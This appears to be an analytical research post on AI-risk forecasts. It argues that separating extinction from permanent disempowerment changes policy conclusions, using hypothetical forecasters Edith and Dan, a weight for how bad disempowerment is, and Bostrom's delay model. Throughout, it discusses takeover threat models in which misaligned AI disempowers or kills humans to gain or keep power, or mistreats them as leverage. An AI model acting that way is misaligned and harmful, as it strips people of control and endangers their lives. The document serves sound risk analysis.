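| Hinton: 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years |
| Hubinger: more than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Nanda: at least 10% | Human extinction | None reported |
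| Christiano: "more like" 10% than 1% | AI takeover | 1 year |
| AI Impacts median: 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment because humans can't control AI | None |

The time limits alone make a large difference to the annual risk. Spread evenly, a 10% risk is about 0.1% a year over a century and about 1% a year over a decade. Christiano's annual figure would be up to a hundred times Ord's, though it is for an outcome that people might survive.

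*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, producing a claim that neither had made. Hubinger's estimate covered the decade to 2036, so moving it to 2030 made it considerably more alarming. The article's summary credits Hubinger with the estimate and gives the right period, but anyone who saw only the headline would have got the person and the date wrong.

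Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to 10%, and the summary added that this was the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached. The condition may have come from his statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. It makes him sound less worried than he is, because a risk that assumes no safeguards is usually much higher than an overall one, as with Christiano's 50% and 15%.

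News coverage often omitted the bracketed words in Marks's statement. Axios printed them, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, ended the quotation at "human extinction". The paraphrase in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* also stopped there. These omissions turned a statement about extinction or something similarly bad into one about extinction alone, as had happened to the AI Impacts result in January 2024.

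Nolan then noted that Hubinger's estimate was close to the 10% median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, though she did mention that the survey covered "similarly severe outcomes". Hubinger's figure was for extinction within ten years, while the survey question also included disempowerment and had no deadline. A respondent who answered 10% might put extinction by 2036 at 1% or less. The comparison makes Hubinger's view look ordinary among researchers when it may be far more pessimistic than theirs.

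Other writers presented Christiano as warning of human extinction, which he had not quite done. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, appeared above a summary that quoted Christiano on loss of control. The Next Web listed him among the people responding to an "extinction warning" and reported that most people could die, but omitted the condition that humans first lose control of superintelligence. Christiano's statement supports Coxon's general alarm but not a claim that everyone will die, because "most people could die" describes only a possibility, and one in which some people survive.

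Axios wrote that Hubinger's position "has been echoed for years" by influential figures, and cited Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Musk's 20% for an unspecified risk and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". Only Hinton's figure is clearly about the outcome Hubinger described. Axios presented the numbers as if they measured the same thing, and only later explained that "doom" covers several paths to catastrophe.

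Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported the episode accurately and briefly. It attributed the figure to Hubinger, kept "more than" and the ten-year limit, and reported Coxon's accusations separately.

The sceptics were also answering different claims. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans, but regarded cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks. This is a reply to Hubinger and mostly doesn't address Christiano's warning about loss of control. The computer scientist Cal Newport made a broader objection in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, which, if he is right, counts against both extinction and an AI takeover. His title describes another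 outcome, however, because killing billions of people would still leave billions alive.

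## Which decisions depend on the division

Edith and Dan both put the combined risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 20%. Edith divides this into 18% extinction and 2% disempowerment with survival, while Dan divides it into 2% extinction and 18% disempowerment with survival. If extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive and no deaths are counted under disempowerment, Edith's estimate implies about 1.5 billion deaths on average and Dan's about 0.16 billion.

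Whether Edith's forecast is worse than Dan's depends on how bad disempowerment is. Let w be its badness relative to extinction, so that w = 0 means it is no loss at all and w = 1 means it is as bad as everyone dying. If certain extinction counts as a loss of 1, the expected losses are:

Edith: 0.18 + 0.02w

Dan: 0.02 + 0.18w

| w | Edith's expected loss | Dan's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
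| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

At w = 0.1, Edith's expected loss is nearly five times Dan's. The two are equal at w = 1, and above that Dan's is larger.

### Moral views and the weight w

People who think most value lies in the long-run future usually set w close to 1. On Bostrom's 2013 figures, humans confined to Earth would have such a tiny fraction of the lives otherwise possible that losing the rest is almost as bad as losing everything. In the gentlest takeover listed in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, nobody dies and human welfare rises quickly. One participant still counted it as doom because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future.

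That reasoning assumes that a civilisation of AI systems would have little value of its own. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, an AI civilisation is worth nothing, and the surviving humans' lives are worth 4. Extinction then loses 100 and disempowerment loses 96, so w is 0.96. If the AI civilisation is instead worth 95, whether or not humans survive, extinction loses 5 and disempowerment loses 1, so w is 0.2. Someone who cares a great deal about the distant future can therefore still think that the main thing to prevent is AI killing people.

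Discounting the future also lowers w. Suppose every year would be equally valuable without discounting, and a year's value is reduced by 3% for each year of delay. Everything more than a century away then makes up about 5% of the total value, so disempowerment that did no harm in its first hundred years could be at most about a twentieth as bad as extinction.

A "person-affecting" view counts only the interests of people who exist now or who will exist whatever we decide. Such a view usually gives a low w, since extinction would kill everyone alive while a comfortable disempowerment might hurt few of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows from caring only about existing people. He does not endorse this as a complete moral view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

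In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader tested that view by imagining that everyone became infertile but lived out their lives happily. No existing person's life would be shorter, yet the reader was confident that practically any elected politician would call it extremely catastrophic. People who react this way care about humanity continuing, and they may also set w low because humanity does continue under disempowerment. Another participant doubted that this concern is strong, citing research by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

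*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but not for extinction, because the children die too. The paper finds that extinction risk always makes people more impatient to consume now. Disempowered parents could still have descendants, although they might have little to leave them.

The weight w exceeds 1 if survivors would be better off dead. *Varieties of Doom* points out that people use "doom" for outcomes both less bad and worse than death. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt mentions that an AI system could bring about the worse kind by mistreating humans to threaten other powerful beings that care about them, though he thinks such motives are unlikely. But w is an average over every kind of disempowerment, so a small chance of something terrible can dominate it. If nine in ten disempowered futures are a tenth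 as bad as extinction and the other one is ten times as bad, w is 1.09.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom's paper shows how much the choice of outcome can matter for policy. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises when:

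(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom has said the calculation is not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, because it leaves out many important considerations, including how people feel about gambling with their lives.

His x is the probability of extinction alone. He writes that the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because misaligned AI might not kill everyone. Even if misalignment were certain, a 3% chance that the AI would keep people alive and give them 1,400 years each would give them 42 years on average, more than the 40 they have now.

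Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people go on dying of old age and disease in the meantime. The delay that maximises life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a success (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero.

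Suppose the risk halves every year, which makes r about 0.69. Edith's 18% for extinction then gives a delay of 2.4 years, and Dan's 2% gives no delay. Using the combined 20% for both would give 2.6 years, which is close for Edith but far too long for Dan.

This calculation assumes that disempowered people also get 1,400 years. If the AI withholds the new medicine, they live only the 40 years they would have had anyway, which is 1,360 fewer than a successful launch would have given them. Measured against that success, w is 0.97, and Dan should wait 2.5 years. So w can be high even for someone who cares only about existing people, if survivors don't share in the benefits of AI.

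For the long-run view, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching against the yearly risk of a catastrophe from other causes. Waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work reduces the expected loss by more than that year's other dangers add to it. If those dangers are 0.1% a year and w is 1, Edith and Dan should both wait about seven years.

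| What matters | w | Edith's best delay | Dan's best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, and survivors get 1,400 years | 0 | 2.4 years | None |
| Existing people, and survivors get 40 years | 0.97 | 2.6 years | 2.5 years |
| The long-run future | 1 | 7.1 years | 7.1 years |

All these delays rest on the assumption that safety research reduces the risk of both outcomes at the same rate. They also depend heavily on that rate. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the best delay in the first row is zero for Edith as well as Dan, because waiting saves too few lives to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

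The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He argues that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, Dan's 2% chance of extinction is already too high for most people, who can reject the launch without knowing Edith's figure. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Anyone who cares this much about consent has a reason to set w higher, even for a comfortable life under AI rule.

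A pause could also increase one risk while reducing the other. Bostrom says one way a pause might backfire is that the strong control apparatus needed to enforce it could make the future more totalitarian. Suppose strict worldwide controls would halve the risk of extinction but add 5 percentage points to the risk of permanent disempowerment by the people who run the controls. Edith's combined risk would fall from 20% to 16%, while Dan's would rise to 24%. Even if they agree that w is 1, Edith should support the controls and Dan should oppose them.

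### Preventing a takeover or surviving one

Some work on AI risk aims to stop AI systems from taking power, and some could improve people's chances if AI systems take power anyway. To compare the two, suppose all of Edith's and Dan's 20% comes from AI takeovers. A prevention project would make a takeover a tenth less likely. A survival project would leave the chance of a takeover unchanged but halve the chance that a takeover kills everyone. The table shows how much expected loss each project would avoid.

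| w | Prevention: Edith | Prevention: Dan | Survival: Edith | Survival: Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

At w = 0.1 both should fund the survival project, and at w = 1 both should fund prevention. At w = 0.5 Edith should choose survival and Dan prevention, although they have the same values and the same combined estimate. The effects are invented, but whatever their sizes, the survival project's value falls to zero as w approaches 1.

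Nesov's example is trying to make AI systems "pseudokind", meaning roughly that they care about humans just enough to keep them alive. He regrets that this also gives AI companies another argument for competing. A company that expects somebody's AI to take over could argue that its own would at least treat people better.

According to Redwood Research's notes, keeping people alive only as uploads might take around a trillionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. But the slight concern for people that this requires probably would not stop an AI system from killing them to win or keep power. Weaker systems may kill more people because they would find it harder to take over without doing so. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, for instance by causing a pandemic. Greenblatt points out that measures against these attempts could save lives even if AI eventually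 took over.

Evidence that AI systems would spare humans has the same effect on the calculation as a successful survival project. If Edith learned something that halved her estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill everyone, she would put extinction at 9% and disempowerment at 11%. At w = 0.1 her expected loss would fall from 0.182 to 0.101, so she should be much less worried. At w = 1 it would stay at 0.20, and at w = 2 it would rise from 0.22 to 0.31. Her combined estimate would remain 20%, so it would not show that her view had changed.

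The evidence so far consists mostly of arguments about motives. Those who expect AI to spare people often point out that this would take only a small share of its resources. Critics answer that a small share can still be a large amount. If AI systems could reach four billion galaxies, a billionth of them would be four galaxies. An AI system that valued its last galaxy as much as its first might not give up four for a species it cared about only slightly.

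### Alice and Bob

Nesov illustrates the confusion over p(doom) with an imaginary conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans will very probably be disempowered. She isn't particularly worried about AI killing everyone. Bob doesn't expect that either, but he thinks it is what Alice means by doom, so he asks her why AI would do it.

Alice then asks for Bob's p(doom), and he says it is about 5%, so building AI is worth the risk. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts that in exchange for AI, but Alice concludes that he thinks disempowerment is only 5% likely.

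Alice and Bob have almost the same expectations, though Bob is slightly more certain that humans will lose control. Their real disagreement may be about w. Bob is willing to accept disempowerment for what AI offers, and Alice may not be. They never discuss this because each thinks the other's forecast is strange.

The combined question would help only if Alice and Bob read it the same way. If both counted every permanent loss of control, Alice would answer about 90% and Bob at least 95%, and they would see that they agree. But Bob might not consider disempowerment "similarly severe" to extinction, and would then leave it out and answer 5% again. If they estimated extinction and disempowerment separately, they could see that they expect the same future and then argue about whether it is acceptable.

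### The case for one number

For some decisions, a single probability covering both outcomes is still enough. Humanity could not recover from either one, so people would have no chance to learn from the mistake. *Not all extinctions are equal* gives the example of an indestructible totalitarian order, which would irreversibly destroy humanity's long-term potential even though people survived. Someone deciding whether to risk any irreversible disaster at all can reasonably add the probabilities.

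But people can be wrong about whether disempowerment is permanent. If the disempowerment would end within a century in a third of the futures Dan has in mind, 6 of his 20 percentage points are not for permanent disempowerment. The same correction would take less than 1 point off Edith's total.

The outcomes also share many causes. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung relies on four premises:

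1. It is possible to build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.
2. If it is possible, somebody will do it.
3. Some of these systems will be misaligned.
4. Disempowering humanity would be useful for many of the goals such systems might have.

None of the premises is about whether anyone survives, so a good objection to any of them is a reason to lower the probabilities of both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and whatever prevents a takeover prevents both outcomes. But some measures address only one of the two. Stricter controls on ordering dangerous DNA, for example, would help against an engineered plague but not against companies and governments gradually handing their decisions to AI.

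Greenblatt goes further in the Redwood Research notes. He thinks that, on typical worldviews, it probably shouldn't change people's actions much whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, because humans would lose power in either case and the future would probably be much worse. That is right if w is high. At w = 0.9, the expected loss from a takeover is 0.91 with a 10% chance of extinction and 0.99 with a 90% chance. At w = 0.1, the losses are 0.19 and 0.91. Those worldviews may be typical among people who work on AI risk, but someone who cares mostly about people alive today would have good reason to act differently in the two cases.

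Another advantage is that a combined estimate requires fewer guesses. To divide the risk, people have to predict what future AI systems will want and decide how to classify unclear cases, such as a few hundred people surviving in captivity. These difficulties are a good reason not to report 13.4% for one outcome and 6.6% for the other, but a weak reason to report no division, since even a rough statement that most of the risk is extinction would be enough to distinguish Edith from Dan.

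Nesov suggests a less obvious reason to be careful with a separate category for disempowerment. The same future can sound hopeful when described as human survival, or hopeless when described as permanent disempowerment. People who want to believe in survival may shift probability to this category from extinction, while people who doubt that AI systems would share their resources may shift it from good futures. As an exercise, he proposes assuming that disempowerment with survival hardly ever happens. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must then explain how it would also keep control. This is useful for testing an argument, but a survey could not use it because it would rule out Dan's view from the start.

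He also thinks the argument for halting AI development still works with "extinction or disempowerment" in place of "extinction", because disempowerment is already pretty bad. Whether it does depends on w. Suppose a halt is justified whenever the expected loss exceeds 0.1. Edith's estimate then justifies a halt at any w, but Dan's justifies one only if w is above 0.44. The argument would not persuade Bob, because he already expects disempowerment and still wants to go ahead.

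For this reason, people campaigning for a halt may do better to talk about extinction. *Levels of Doom* recommends keeping concern about extinction separate from concern about disempowerment, because not everyone will think disempowerment is bad, or that it can be avoided even in a good future. *Varieties of Doom* objects to mixing the outcomes for political purposes, because this creates an "illusion of deeper agreement" about what will happen. A coalition built on the combined number could split as soon as someone proposed a plan in which everyone survives and AI takes charge.

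The survey's wording, which Grace widened to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, also supports combining the two outcomes. If respondents count only disempowerment that is about as bad as extinction, w is close to 1 for everything in their answer, and the division hardly affects the loss they expect. But respondents use their own moral views to decide what is as bad as extinction, so their answers are a poor measure of what they expect to happen, though they may be a fair measure of how worried each person is.

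### Three ways to report the same risk

Edith and Dan could report their estimates in three ways, if all the risk again comes from takeovers:

| Format | Edith | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 20% | 20% |
| Separate | 18% extinction, 2% disempowerment | 2% extinction, 18% disempowerment |
| Takeover, then survival | 20% takeover, with a 10% chance that humans survive it | 20% takeover, with a 90% chance that humans survive it |

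The combined format is the shortest, and keeping it lets researchers compare a survey's results with earlier years. It works best for very low estimates, because if someone answers 1%, for most purposes it won't matter which outcome they had in mind. The format is much less informative for the estimates between 5% and 50% that people argue about most.

With separate estimates, readers can apply their own value of w or add the two figures to get a total. But asking about the two outcomes separately may raise that total, which is known as the unpacking effect. Only an experiment that splits the AI Impacts wording could measure by how much.

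Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction uses the third format. This format is useful because it separates the chance of a takeover from what a takeover would do to people. Edith and Dan agree about the first and disagree only about the second. Research on keeping AI under control should mostly change the estimated chance of a takeover, while research on how AI systems would treat powerless humans should mostly change the estimated chance that a takeover causes extinction.

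However, a takeover might kill half of humanity and leave the rest alive. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that p(doom) could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. That fraction is enough to calculate the effect on the life expectancy of people alive now, but not the chance of extinction. An estimate in this format should therefore give both the chance of extinction and the expected fraction of people who die.

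The format also omits outcomes that don't involve a takeover. Dan's 20% might consist of an 8% chance of a takeover that everyone survives, a 10% chance that institutions gradually and permanently hand over control to AI, and a 2% chance that terrorists release an AI-designed plague that kills everyone. If he reported only takeover and survival, he would seem to expect an 8% risk of disempowerment and no risk of extinction. He would need to list the gradual handover and the plague separately.
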